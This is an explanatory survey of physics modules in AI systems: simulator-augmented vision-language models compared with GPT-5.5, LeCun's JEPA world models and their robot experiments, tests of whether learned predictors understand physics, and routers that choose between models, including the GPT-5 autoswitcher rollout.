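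### Against a stronger general model

A developer who wants better answers about physics could also buy a better general model. Zeng and colleagues compared their system with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 4,280 questions from CLEVRER, 1,950 from ContPhy and 60 about real videos. The figures are the percentages of questions each system answered correctly.

| Questions | Gemini-3-Flash alone | GPT-5.5 alone | Asking the World |
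|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, all | 34.3 | 67.2 | 80.8 |
| CLEVRER, counterfactual | 16.6 | 51.3 | 75.2 |
| ContPhy, all | 42.5 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| ContPhy, physical properties | 60.0 | 75.5 | 81.7 |
| ContPhy, predictive | 43.9 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| ContPhy, counterfactual | 23.2 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| ContPhy, goal-driven | 22.4 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| Real videos | 33.3 | 43.3 | 71.7 |

The system beats its own base model by a wide margin everywhere. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is clear on CLEVRER but only 3.5 points on ContPhy, and GPT-5.5 is ahead on ContPhy's counterfactual and goal-driven questions. GPT-5.5 was also at a disadvantage, because it received eight still frames from each video while Gemini-3-Flash received the whole clip. OpenAI and its competitors have since released newer general models, so these scores probably understate what a general model can now do alone.

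General models seem to be gaining much of the ability that the module supplied. GPT-4o answered 27.3% of the CLEVRER questions under the same conditions, and OpenAI's newer model scored 40 points higher without a simulator. On ContPhy, replacing Gemini-3-Flash with GPT-5.5 raises the score by 24.6 points, while building the simulation system around Gemini-3-Flash raises it by 28.1.

The team did not test its system with GPT-5.5, which would have settled the matter. If GPT-5.5 with the simulator scored 95% on CLEVRER, the simulator would clearly still supply something the model lacks, but if it scored 70%, a developer could drop the simulator. The substitutions the team did try don't help much. Asking the World raised Qwen3-VL, an open model, from 38.9% to 76.3% on the 100 CLEVRER scenes, but Qwen3-VL starts from about the same level as Gemini-3-Flash.

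Neither approach does well on problems that depend on an object's hidden properties. Yang and colleagues tested PhysMind on Physion++, in which a system has to infer an object's mass, friction or bounciness from its motion and then predict whether two objects will touch. PhysMind was right in 59.6% of 384 trials and GPT-5.5 in 58.1%, a difference of six trials, while random guessing scored 49.0%. Some trials come in pairs that start from the same arrangement but end differently because the hidden property differs. PhysMind got both trials right in 27.1% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 22.4%, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

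Simulators may stay in use even where general models match their performance, because they may be cheaper. PhysMind's fees for its general model were about 1.7 cents per CLEVRER question, while GPT-5.5 cost more than six times as much and scored 5 points lower. The 1.7 cents excludes the computing needed to run the vision models and fit the simulation.

The result on real videos is the most striking and the least certain. CLEVRER and ContPhy videos come out of simulators, so a simulator has a fair chance of reproducing them exactly, whereas real tables are uneven and real balls spin. Asking the World answered 43 of the 60 questions about real videos correctly, against 26 for GPT-5.5. The system's 95% confidence interval, about 59% to 81%, is entirely above GPT-5.5's, which is roughly 32% to 56%. But each of the three kinds of scene had only 20 videos. The system got 14 of the 20 yes-or-no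 questions about bouncing balls right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The team kept only billiards questions that people could answer confidently after watching from several cameras, which removed the most ambiguous cases.

### How an early mistake becomes a precise wrong answer

Gemini-3-Flash can correct almost anything in a simulated world until it commits to it. Afterwards it can choose a different experiment or correct which object it removes, but it can't change an object's shape, material or fitted numbers. These stay fixed because comparing a table with and without the brown ball only makes sense if everything else stays the same, but this means that a mistake left in the world affects every question that depends on it.

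The billiards example shows how such a mistake looks from outside. Suppose that without the brown ball, the white ball hits the red one head-on at 1 metre per second, and both weigh the same. The red ball leaves at a speed of

v = (1 + e) / 2

where e is the bounciness, the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they approached. With the rolling resistance of 0.025 from before, a ball rolls 2 × v² metres. If e is 0.9, the red ball leaves at 0.95 metres per second and can roll 1.81 metres. If the fit has wrongly settled on 0.5, it leaves at 0.75 and stops after 1.13 metres. A black ball 1.5 metres away gets hit in one simulation and not in the other. In both cases the engine outputs an exact trajectory, and nothing in it indicates that the bounciness was wrong.

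Zeng and colleagues tell the model to return "unresolved" if it can't determine an answer from the evidence. This safeguard is meant for missing evidence, but an incorrect simulation still produces plenty of consistent evidence.

A simulation can match the video closely and still use the wrong physical values. Cherian and colleagues point out that many combinations of mass, friction and other properties produce tracks that look the same. In their experiments with a real robot, a box weighed about 18 grams, but estimates of its mass ranged from under 1 gram with CMA-ES to 49 grams with another standard search. LLMPhy's best estimate was 12 grams. PhysMind has a related limitation, since a collision reveals only the ratio between two objects' masses. If two objects never touched in the video, even indirectly through others, the system has to guess the ratio from their appearance. Counterfactual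 questions are often about such objects, because removing one thing lets two others meet. The guess is reliable for billiard balls, which all weigh about the same, but not for a hollow ball and a solid one that look alike.

Even small errors in a simulation can lower accuracy. In another experiment on the 100 CLEVRER scenes, Zeng and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy method with a random search allowed the same number of simulations. The typical distance between simulated and tracked positions grew from 0.8 to 3.5 centimetres, and accuracy fell from 82.8% to 43.5%. With default numbers and no fitting, the distance was 29 centimetres and accuracy was 26.7%, lower than the 35.4% that Gemini-3-Flash had scored from the video alone. A bad simulation can be worse than none, which is one reason to have a router decide when to run one. Accuracy also depended on the engine. The same search reached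 73.8% with MuJoCo, an established robotics engine, and 53.6% with PhysMind's own physical model.

Better fitting helped less on ContPhy, where it raised accuracy from 60.6% to 67.7% but left the counterfactual score at 63.0%. If the fitted numbers were the main problem, that score should have changed. The counterfactual mistakes may instead come from the choice of representation, the reconstructed shapes, or the engine's treatment of liquids and soft materials, none of which better fitting can fix.

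Some errors occur when the model matches the words of a question to objects in the simulation. A question may refer to "the brown ball", but the simulator identifies objects only by number, so the system keeps a table that links each object's appearance to its number. When the team removed the table and its accompanying pictures, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 70.1% on CLEVRER and from 68.0% to 62.5% on ContPhy. The simulator was as accurate as before, but the model had more trouble identifying the right object.

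An engineer can look for PhysMind's faults by replaying its simulation next to the video and seeing where the two differ, which is impossible with a general model that answers directly. The replay can't check what happens after the brown ball is gone, since there is no video of that. Yang and colleagues traced by hand all 117 errors PhysMind made on 100 CLEVRER scenes. They attributed 37 to seeing the objects or recovering their positions, 33 to fitting the motion, 23 to small inaccuracies that grew over time, and 15 to objects that were hardly visible. Only 9 errors, about 8%, arose outside the building of the simulated world. Their method somewhat favours this result, because they assigned each error to the earliest fault that could explain it and so did not count later faults in the same answer.

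### What "generalist physical reasoning" covers

Zeng and colleagues describe their system as a generalist at physical reasoning. It is much broader than PhysMind, which handles only rigid bodies and whose only edit is to remove an object. It can also simulate materials acting on each other, such as a rope lifting a weight, and it can handle the puddle that a describing module trained on rigid blocks could not.

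However, the five materials closely match those in the benchmarks. CLEVRER needs rigid bodies, and ContPhy adds fluids, cloth, ropes and soft balls. The scores therefore measure how well the system handles materials its engineers already provided for, and the team reports no test on anything else. The five materials do not include shattering glass, melting ice or burning paper. People and animals are also missing, and physics engines do not model why they move.

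A system can also handle some materials much better than others. ContPRO, which Zheng and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, joined ChatGPT to two particle simulators and received exact 3D data that ordinary video doesn't provide. It beat human volunteers at predicting liquids, by 68.3% to 42.9%, and soft balls, by 88.6% to 58.8%, but on goal-driven questions about ropes it scored 2.3% and the volunteers 84.0%. Asking the World is probably less uneven, but its published ContPhy scores are averages over the four kinds of scene, so a weakness in one would not show.

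The combination does well on the joint-task test. Gemini-3-Flash could not answer the counterfactual questions without a simulator, and the simulator can't read a question or recognise a ball. On the new-task test, the combination has to work within limits that its engineers set. If the billiard balls contained magnets, like the blocks in the earlier example, Gemini-3-Flash could refit the numbers or choose another of the five materials, but the operations that Zeng and colleagues list don't let it write a new law of force. An engineer would have to add one, unless developers replaced the engine with a learned world model, which gets its rules of motion from data.

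Both Tsinghua papers call their systems "training-free", but these systems also depend on their engineers' knowledge. PhysMind instructs its general model to label an object "metal" only if it visibly is, and otherwise "rubber". That rule works for the shiny and matt shapes in CLEVRER, but in a kitchen it would mislabel plates and wooden spoons as rubber.

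## World models as the physics part of a planned general system

A learned world model derives its rules of motion from recordings instead of having a programmer write them. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants to make such a model the centre of a general-purpose machine, and his company AMI Labs is working on this. He starts with the module that predicts the world and plans the other parts around it, whereas the developers of the systems described so far added physics to an existing language model.

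### Three things called a world model

"World model" and "physics module" are loose terms. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the company led by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, sorts world models by what they output. A *renderer* outputs pictures. Given the tower of blocks, it produces a film of the collapse that looks right to a viewer, even if two blocks briefly pass through each other. A *simulator* outputs the state of the world, such as each block's shape, position and speed, in a form that people and programs can calculate with. A *planner* outputs actions, such as which block the robot should lift.

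A developer who confuses them can build a system that fails in odd ways. World Labs gives the example of a generated drone shot in which the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the streets. Even 3D shapes made for a simulator can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that cut through themselves, and a physics engine that uses them will produce meaningless results.

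LeCun's world model predicts states, as a simulator does, but expresses them as long vectors instead of coordinates. It becomes part of a planner when combined with a search over possible actions, so it doesn't quite fit any of the three.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun (2022) set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which he calls a position paper about his vision rather than a traditional technical paper. The robot in front of the tower can illustrate the design's six modules.

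*Perception* turns the camera picture into an estimate of the current state, here three blocks leaning to the right with a glass beside them. The *world model* predicts how that state will change if the robot takes a proposed series of actions. The *cost* module scores each predicted state, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, divide this module into an intrinsic cost and a critic. The intrinsic cost is fixed, so a designer could use it to penalise broken objects permanently. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost, so it might learn that leaning towers tend to end in breakages.

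The *actor* proposes actions and looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. *Short-term memory* stores past and predicted states with their costs, so the robot can take account of the glass even when its arm blocks the view. The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to the task. If the robot moves from stacking blocks to pouring water, the configurator might set the perception module to pick out liquids and the cost module to penalise spills. VentureBeat describes the configurator as the key module for handling many tasks with one architecture. LeCun's machine would reconfigure the same model for pouring water instead of switching to a different one, as a router would.

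According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the design assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change the final cost. The actor can use that information to improve an action directly instead of trying alternatives at random. Differentiability also lets training adjust several modules together, which makes faults harder to trace to one module, because one may learn to compensate for another's mistakes.

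### Choosing the cheapest predicted future

The systems that researchers have built so far use a simple cost. A person gives the robot a picture of the goal, and the cost is the distance between the predicted state and the goal state:

cost = ‖P(z, a) − g‖

Here z is the vector for the current picture, a is a proposed action, P(z, a) is the vector that the world model predicts, and g is the vector for the goal picture. The bars mean that the system adds up the differences between the two vectors, number by number. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the goal is (0.8, 0.2):

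| Proposed action | Predicted vector | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push the block left | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Push the block right | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Lift the block | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.1 + 0.0 = 0.1 |

The robot lifts the block, takes a new picture and plans again. The real vectors are much longer. V-JEPA 2, a model from LeCun's group at Meta, turns a single picture into about 360,000 numbers.

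A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns these vectors and the predictions at the same time. During training, the system hides parts of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into vectors, and another uses them to predict the vectors of the hidden parts. Because the system never has to predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, while still representing the path of a thrown ball.

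With this method, the encoder could make the predictions perfect but useless by giving every video the same vector. Researchers call this *collapse*, and every JEPA needs some way to prevent it. V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training step doesn't adjust directly.

### Do language models lack this part?

AMI Labs says that generative models, which learn to produce the next piece of data, have been astonishingly successful with language, but argues that they work badly on data from cameras and other sensors because so much of it is unpredictable. LeCun (2026) claims in lecture slides that generative models that predict tokens "simply do not work" on continuous, noisy data with many dimensions. French Tech Journal paraphrases him as saying that a language model can't mentally simulate pouring water into a glass or pushing an object off a table.

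The claim is hard to defend when stated that broadly. A language model can explain that a glass pushed off a table will fall and probably break, and GPT-5.5 answered about half of the counterfactual collision questions in CLEVRER without a simulator. Video generators also learn some physics without a separate physics module. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested three diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise. Small classifiers that used the models' internal vectors could tell possible events from impossible ones about as well as classifiers that used vectors from encoders such as V-JEPA 2. Classifiers that used the compressed video fed into the diffusion models did no better than chance, so the networks must have produced the useful information themselves.

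World Labs expects the separate kinds of world model to merge. It argues that a model which understood how a cup sits on a table could draw the cup from any angle, simulate pushing it and plan how to grasp it, so one network should eventually do all three. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of data, because internet video is plentiful but 3D models with physical properties and recordings of robots at work are scarce.

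The two sides are closer than they sound, since V-JEPA 2 also learns its physics inside a network, without being given Newton's laws. They disagree about whether a network should predict pixels and tokens or something more abstract, and about whether a planner needs a separate predictor that it can run thousands of times before acting. The second question matters in practice because a robot needs to compare its options quickly.

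### V-JEPA 2 on a real robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model in two stages. They first trained an encoder with up to 1 billion weights on more than 1 million hours of internet video with no labels for the actions shown. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts what the camera will show after a given movement.

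The team ran it on the same type of arm in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The comparison system, Octo, imitates recorded robot movements and doesn't search over predictions. Its developers had trained it on more than 1 million recorded movements, and Assran and colleagues then trained it further on the whole dataset from which they had taken their own 62 hours. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, out of ten in each laboratory.

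| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

V-JEPA 2-AC was clearly better at handling objects, but the figures are rough. It succeeded more often at placing a cup than at grasping one, even though placing a cup requires grasping it. The difference is three attempts out of 20 and could easily be chance.

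The team also planned with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that they had adapted to predict the effects of the arm's movements. Cosmos took 4 minutes to plan each movement, and all 20 attempts to pick up and place an object failed. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidate movements, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. This supports LeCun's preference for abstract prediction, at least for planning. But the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a group with more experience of it might get better results.

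People still supplied much of the plan. For picking and placing, the robot received three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final position. It moved from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. The team also tried camera positions by hand until one worked, because the model has to infer the arm's "left" and "forward" directions from the picture. The system has no equivalent of the configurator or the critic, and its cost is only a distance to a picture.

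V-JEPA 2-AC passes a modest version of the new-task test. It handled unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms. Because it searches for actions, it can produce new behaviour from a new goal picture without more training, which a library of finished skills can't do. However, these results come from one type of arm doing simple tabletop work.

### H-JEPA and longer plans

V-JEPA 2-AC needed the intermediate pictures because planning gets much harder as plans get longer. If a robot has four choices at each of 16 steps, there are 4^16 possible plans, or about 4.3 billion. Dividing the task into four stretches of four steps leaves 4^4 = 256 plans for each stretch, or about 1,000 in all. Longer predictions are also less accurate, because each step builds on the previous step's errors.

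*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMI Labs, New York University and other institutions, lets the system find the intermediate goals itself. It stacks several JEPAs. The lowest predicts the immediate future, and each higher level predicts in steps twice as long, using its own vectors. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the level that moves the robot.

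In one simulation, a four-legged "ant" has to walk through a maze. Its legs swing quickly while its position changes slowly, and only the position can be predicted far ahead. The model's higher levels kept the ant's position and largely lost the pose of its legs, although nobody specified that they should. The ordinary single-level model succeeded in 18% of the tasks, compared with 39% for two levels, 73% for three and 63% for four.

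The improvement came from combining the levels. When the three-level model planned with only its lowest level and used the higher levels' vectors to measure distance to the goal, it succeeded in 21% or 22% of the tasks. A rival system that used several time scales but one shared set of vectors scored a little over half as high as the full three-level model.

The maze was also the most favourable of the four simulated environments. The three-level version did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were short. Training a third level requires longer clips, so only 58% of the usual data could be used. In both block-handling tasks, the higher levels didn't learn to drop fast details, because no part of the scene changed much faster than the rest. The team also used recordings of real robots, but only to compare planned paths with those of human operators. They have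 yet to show that the gains carry over to a physical robot.

### A reasoning model and a movement model

Google DeepMind divides its robot systems differently. Francis (2025) reports in *DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 1.5* that the system has two models. One acts as an "orchestrator" that plans the task and uses digital tools, and the other, a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera pictures and instructions into motor commands. The successor, Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July, keeps this split. Its reasoning model, ER 2, talks to people and plans tasks that last several minutes, and a separate VLA can control an entire humanoid robot.

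Neither model is dedicated to physics. The reasoning model needs some physics to decide that the top block should come off first, and the movement model needs some to lift it without disturbing the others. If the tower falls, an engineer can check the reasoning model's instruction. If the instruction was sensible, the fault is probably in the movement model, but an instruction that is sensible for one arm may be impossible for another. Hansen and Xu write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the reasoning model can hand over to "any given" VLA. This allows many pairings, and each needs its own tests.

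Google DeepMind claims that a smaller version of the movement model can adapt to completely new robot bodies with a few hours of data. This would be useful, but the claim is about new bodies rather than new tasks, and it includes a training time but no success rate. The adaptation also requires new training data, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC worked in its two new laboratories without any.

### Does a good predictor understand physics?

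V-JEPA 2 learned to predict video, so we might expect it to detect impossible events in a video. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos covering four principles that infants learn early: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either continues straight or changes direction. Continuing straight is possible without the obstacle and impossible with it, so the ball's motion alone doesn't show whether the event is possible. For models that predict video, the team measured "surprise", the gap between the predicted vectors and the actual ones. A model is right if its surprise is greater for the impossible event.

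On the main set, people were right 96.4% of the time, V-JEPA 2 57.5%, and Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.6%. Guessing gives 50%. The team reported each model's best score from several settings, which makes the models look better. The first V-JEPA scored 53.8% here, compared with 98.3% on the original IntPhys, which has simpler scenes. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that models can partly solve many such benchmarks from appearance or general patterns of motion, so the earlier score may have overstated what V-JEPA had learned about physics.

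The low scores could also reflect poor memory. Objects in IntPhys 2 disappear from view for longer than in earlier tests, and some of the models take in only 16 frames at a time. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that a single surprise score for a whole video may reflect differences elsewhere in the scene and miss the model's reaction to the impossible event.

Instead of using surprise scores, researchers can train a classifier on a model's internal vectors, but the results are not much better. All the models that *The Invisible Hand of Physics* tested this way scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a classifier using V-JEPA 2's vectors picked the correct visual appearance out of four about 98% of the time, but separated possible from impossible events only about 58% of the time. The two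 tasks are too different to compare directly, but 58% is still a low score.

Planetary motion allows a stricter test, because the correct law is known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The team then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

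F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by the network's answers. In five samples of solar systems it found five different laws, all wrong. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't include the distance at all. When the team gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

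Asking the network about force was a fair test, even though a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass. Two planets with very different masses can follow the same orbit, but the team gave the network two correct force values from each test orbit. Because the masses don't change along an orbit, the network only had to work out how the force varies with distance. It also failed when the team trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other.

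The experiment used a small network trained only on orbits, so it can't show what a large general model knows. It does weaken one common argument for physics inside a single network. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a classifier may be able to read the state of the world from a network's vectors even if the network doesn't use that information when it learns a new task.

### Why the fault stays hidden

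A world model is trained to make correct predictions, and the usual tests check the same predictions, so any internal shortcut that produces them will pass. The error appears only when another module uses the model's output for something the shortcut doesn't cover.

Vafa and colleagues saw this happen in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top suggestions were legal at least about 90% of the time. When they trained one of these networks further to show the whole board, it often misplaced pieces, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently exactly the same as those on the real board. A module that counts the pieces to see who is winning would therefore get wrong numbers, even though one that only needs a legal move would be unaffected.

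V-JEPA 2-AC has a milder fault of this kind. In one test, the arm needed to move 10 centimetres, but the best movement according to the model's predictions was about 5 centimetres in the right direction. The robot takes a new picture and plans again after every movement, so it still gets there, but it takes more steps. If a safety module used the same predictions to check whether one long movement would hit a glass, it could be wrong by half the distance.

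The clearest case is H-JEPA. Zhang and colleagues first trained its basic model on real-robot videos only to predict well and to keep its vectors spread out, which prevents collapse. The background is easy to predict because it stays the same during a video, and it also spreads the vectors out because it differs between videos. The model could therefore meet both requirements by recording the background and leaving out the robot. A planner using this model scored zero, no better than leaving the arm still. The team solved the problem by also training the model to infer the action taken between two successive states, which is impossible if the vectors contain no information about the robot.

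Planning can also magnify rare errors. Suppose a world model is right about 99% of possible movements but wrongly predicts that the other 1% will reach the goal. Among 800 candidates, about eight will be such mistakes. Since the planner selects the movement with the best predicted result, it is likely to choose one of them. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, partly because larger movements were rare in the training data and predictions are least reliable for rare movements.

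Engineers can't find these faults by reading the vectors. Zhang and colleagues trained extra networks to turn H-JEPA's vectors back into pictures, and engineers could probably spot a missing robot in those. They couldn't spot a wrong law of force that way, because the pictures of the planets would still be correct.

Engineers can also build some of the physics into the model. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers had built in his laws of motion. Building in physics makes the module safer to reuse, but a learned world model was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

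## Routers that choose which model answers

Simulations are slow and sometimes wrong, and many questions don't need one, so a system that contains a simulator needs a way to decide when to run it. A router makes that decision for each request.

Suppose the right specialist for a request answers correctly 95% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time, and the router picks the right one 90% of the time. The system's accuracy is

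0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885

or 88.5%. Of the 11.5% of requests that go wrong, 4.5 points come from specialists failing at their own kind of request (0.90 × 0.05) and 7 points come from requests that went to the wrong specialist (0.10 × 0.70). A tenth of the requests thus produces about 60% of the errors. Raising the specialists' accuracy from 95% to 97% would add 1.8 points to the total, while raising the router's from 90% to 95% would add 3.25.

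A developer can use the same calculation to work out whether the specialists are worth having. If a single general model would get 85% of these requests right, the router has to choose correctly about 85% of the time just to match it.

A router has to choose a model before the answer is known, so it relies on the request's wording, its topic and any attached picture. Its worst errors therefore depend on how a request looks rather than how hard it is. "The queen leaves her castle at noon and drives 40 kilometres at 80 kilometres an hour. When does she arrive?" is easy, but a router might send it to a chess program because it mentions a queen and a castle. "Is 8,633 a prime number?" is short and plain, so a router might send it to a fast model, although finding the factors (89 and 97) by trial division takes two dozen attempts.

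Routing errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If all the misrouted requests came from users who phrase things in one unusual way, those users would get 30% accuracy while the average stayed at 88.5%. Testing each specialist on its own kind of request would give 95% every time and would not reveal the problem. However, an engineer who suspects that a request was misrouted can check by running it through the other models.

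### Choosing between simulation and reasoning in text

*Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for physics questions about videos. The whole system, which the team from Harvard and the company Sakana AI calls the Hybrid Simulation and Reasoning model, can answer in two ways. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a VLM works through the question step by step in text. In simulation, a video generator produces a film of what happens, and a VLM uses the film to answer the question.

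The simulator is a fine-tuned version of LTX-Video, a diffusion model, so World Labs would call it a renderer. Counterfactual questions need extra steps. If the question is where a liquid would flow without the pink stick, Gemini-3-Pro lists the change and rewrites the question without the hypothetical condition, an image model edits the stick out of the starting picture, and LTX-Video generates a video from the edited picture. The router's single simulator option is therefore a pipeline of several models, any of which can fail.

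The router is tiny. Two existing encoders turn the question and the first frame of the video into 1,230 numbers, and a network with about 760,000 weights turns those into a number between 0 and 1. Because the router gets only the first frame, it has no information about how anything moves.

To train it, Wang and colleagues answered every training question five times with each method. If p_sim is the average score from simulation and p_cot the average score from chain-of-thought reasoning, the number that the router learns to predict is

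target = p_sim / (p_sim + p_cot)

A target above 0.5 means simulation did better. The system simulates only if the router's prediction is above 0.53. The extra 0.03 is a penalty for the computing simulation uses. Some invented cases show how the rule works. Partly correct answers earn half a point, so a method can score 4.5 out of 5.

| Simulation | Text reasoning | Target | Choice at 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
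| 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.571 | Simulation |
| 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.429 | Text |
| 4.5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 / 1.7 = 0.529 | Text |
| 1 of 5 | 0.5 of 5 | 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.667 | Simulation |

For a new question, the router estimates this target without running either method. If it predicts 0.571, as in the first row, the system uses simulation.

Simulation gains half a point over five attempts in both of the last two rows, but the rule rewards that gain only in the last row, where both methods mostly fail. The threshold requires simulation to score about 13% higher than text in relative terms, so the required gap in points grows with the text score. A developer who cared about correct answers per unit of computing might prefer to train on the difference between the scores.

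The team tested the system on scenes of liquids running past sticks into containers and scenes of bouncing balls. On counterfactual questions about liquids, simulation scored 10 points higher than text reasoning with Gemini-3-Pro as the VLM and 17 points higher with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. On questions about the balls' physical properties, text reasoning scored 27 points higher than simulation. Neither method was consistently better on predictive questions. The routed system came close to the better method in each category and had the best average with both VLMs.

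The router reproduced much of this division without being given each question's category. With Gemini-3-Pro, it sent 48% of the counterfactual questions to simulation but only 28% of the property questions.

The 10-point lead is less reliable than it sounds because the dataset has only 116 counterfactual questions about liquids, so 10 points is at most about 12 questions. Gemini-3-Pro's reasoning effort when reading the films also mattered as much as the choice of method. Simulation scored 54.1% on these questions with low effort and 43.5% with high effort. It never scored above 57% in any of the predictive or counterfactual categories in that comparison, so the router was often choosing between two methods that were both likely to fail.

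Wang and colleagues argue that the router does not rely on trivial features of the text, and give two questions as evidence. Both ask which container the light blue liquid would reach if one stick were removed. The router chose simulation when the stick was pink and text when it was orange. This rules out a router that reacts only to the words "if" and "removed". But they do not say whether either choice was right, and a router that reacted to the names of colours could make the same two choices.

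### Why a general model made a poor router

The team also tested Gemini-3-Pro in place of the small network, using it to classify each question as needing a simulation or not. Its output was almost always no, so nearly all questions went to text reasoning, including the counterfactual questions on which simulation did better.

The triage agent described earlier, also a general model, usually chose correctly between a module for stacks and one for collisions, but that choice depended only on what was in the picture. Here, the right choice depends on which method will succeed, which the question doesn't state. The small network had learned from ten graded attempts at every training question, while Gemini-3-Pro had no record of its own failures. The team's instructions to Gemini-3-Pro included no examples of past successes and failures, and it might do better with them.

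Such a record can carry over from one model to another. A router trained on Qwen3-VL-4B's attempts also worked well when Gemini-3-Pro answered the questions, so a developer can collect the training data with a cheap model. But a router can't make up for a weak model. The routed system failed with an even smaller Qwen model, which got stuck repeating itself on questions such as whether two liquids were equally dense.

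### The router in GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as several models behind a router. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* presents the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. Users had previously picked such models from a menu, and Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted the router as a way to deal with that confusing menu.

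Both models are generalists, and the router chose between them by how much effort a question deserved rather than by its subject. OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. The first two signals are flawed because a user who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to switch and may even prefer the wrong answer.

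Altman said that GPT-5's router, the "autoswitcher", was out of action for part of its first day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* reported that the system kept choosing its weaker models unless people added phrases like "think harder".

Some invented numbers show how much a broken switch can cost. Suppose the fast model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, the reasoning model gets 90% of both, and a fifth of all questions are hard. With a perfect router, the system is right 90% of the time. If every question goes to the fast model, the figure drops to

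0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80

Average accuracy falls by 10 points, but all of the loss is on hard questions, where accuracy falls from 90% to 40%. People trying out a new model with difficult questions would have noticed the drop most. The fault was in one component, as advocates of modular systems would hope, and OpenAI identified it within a day, but to users all of GPT-5 seemed bad.

The outage was probably not the only problem, because in the same statement Altman announced changes to the router's "decision boundary" so that users would get the right model more often (reproduced by the software developer Willison, 2025). He also promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to select reasoning manually.

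thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, collected reactions from users. One called the router "a total mistake" because it forced them to choose the reasoning model for everything. Another felt unable to evaluate GPT-5 at all without knowing what the router was doing. That complaint is a serious one for anyone who tests routed systems, because a published score may describe one of the models while users get a mixture. OpenAI's launch post notes that its evaluations used high reasoning effort, the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

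### How OpenAI moved away from automatic routing

OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. Altman expected most people to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

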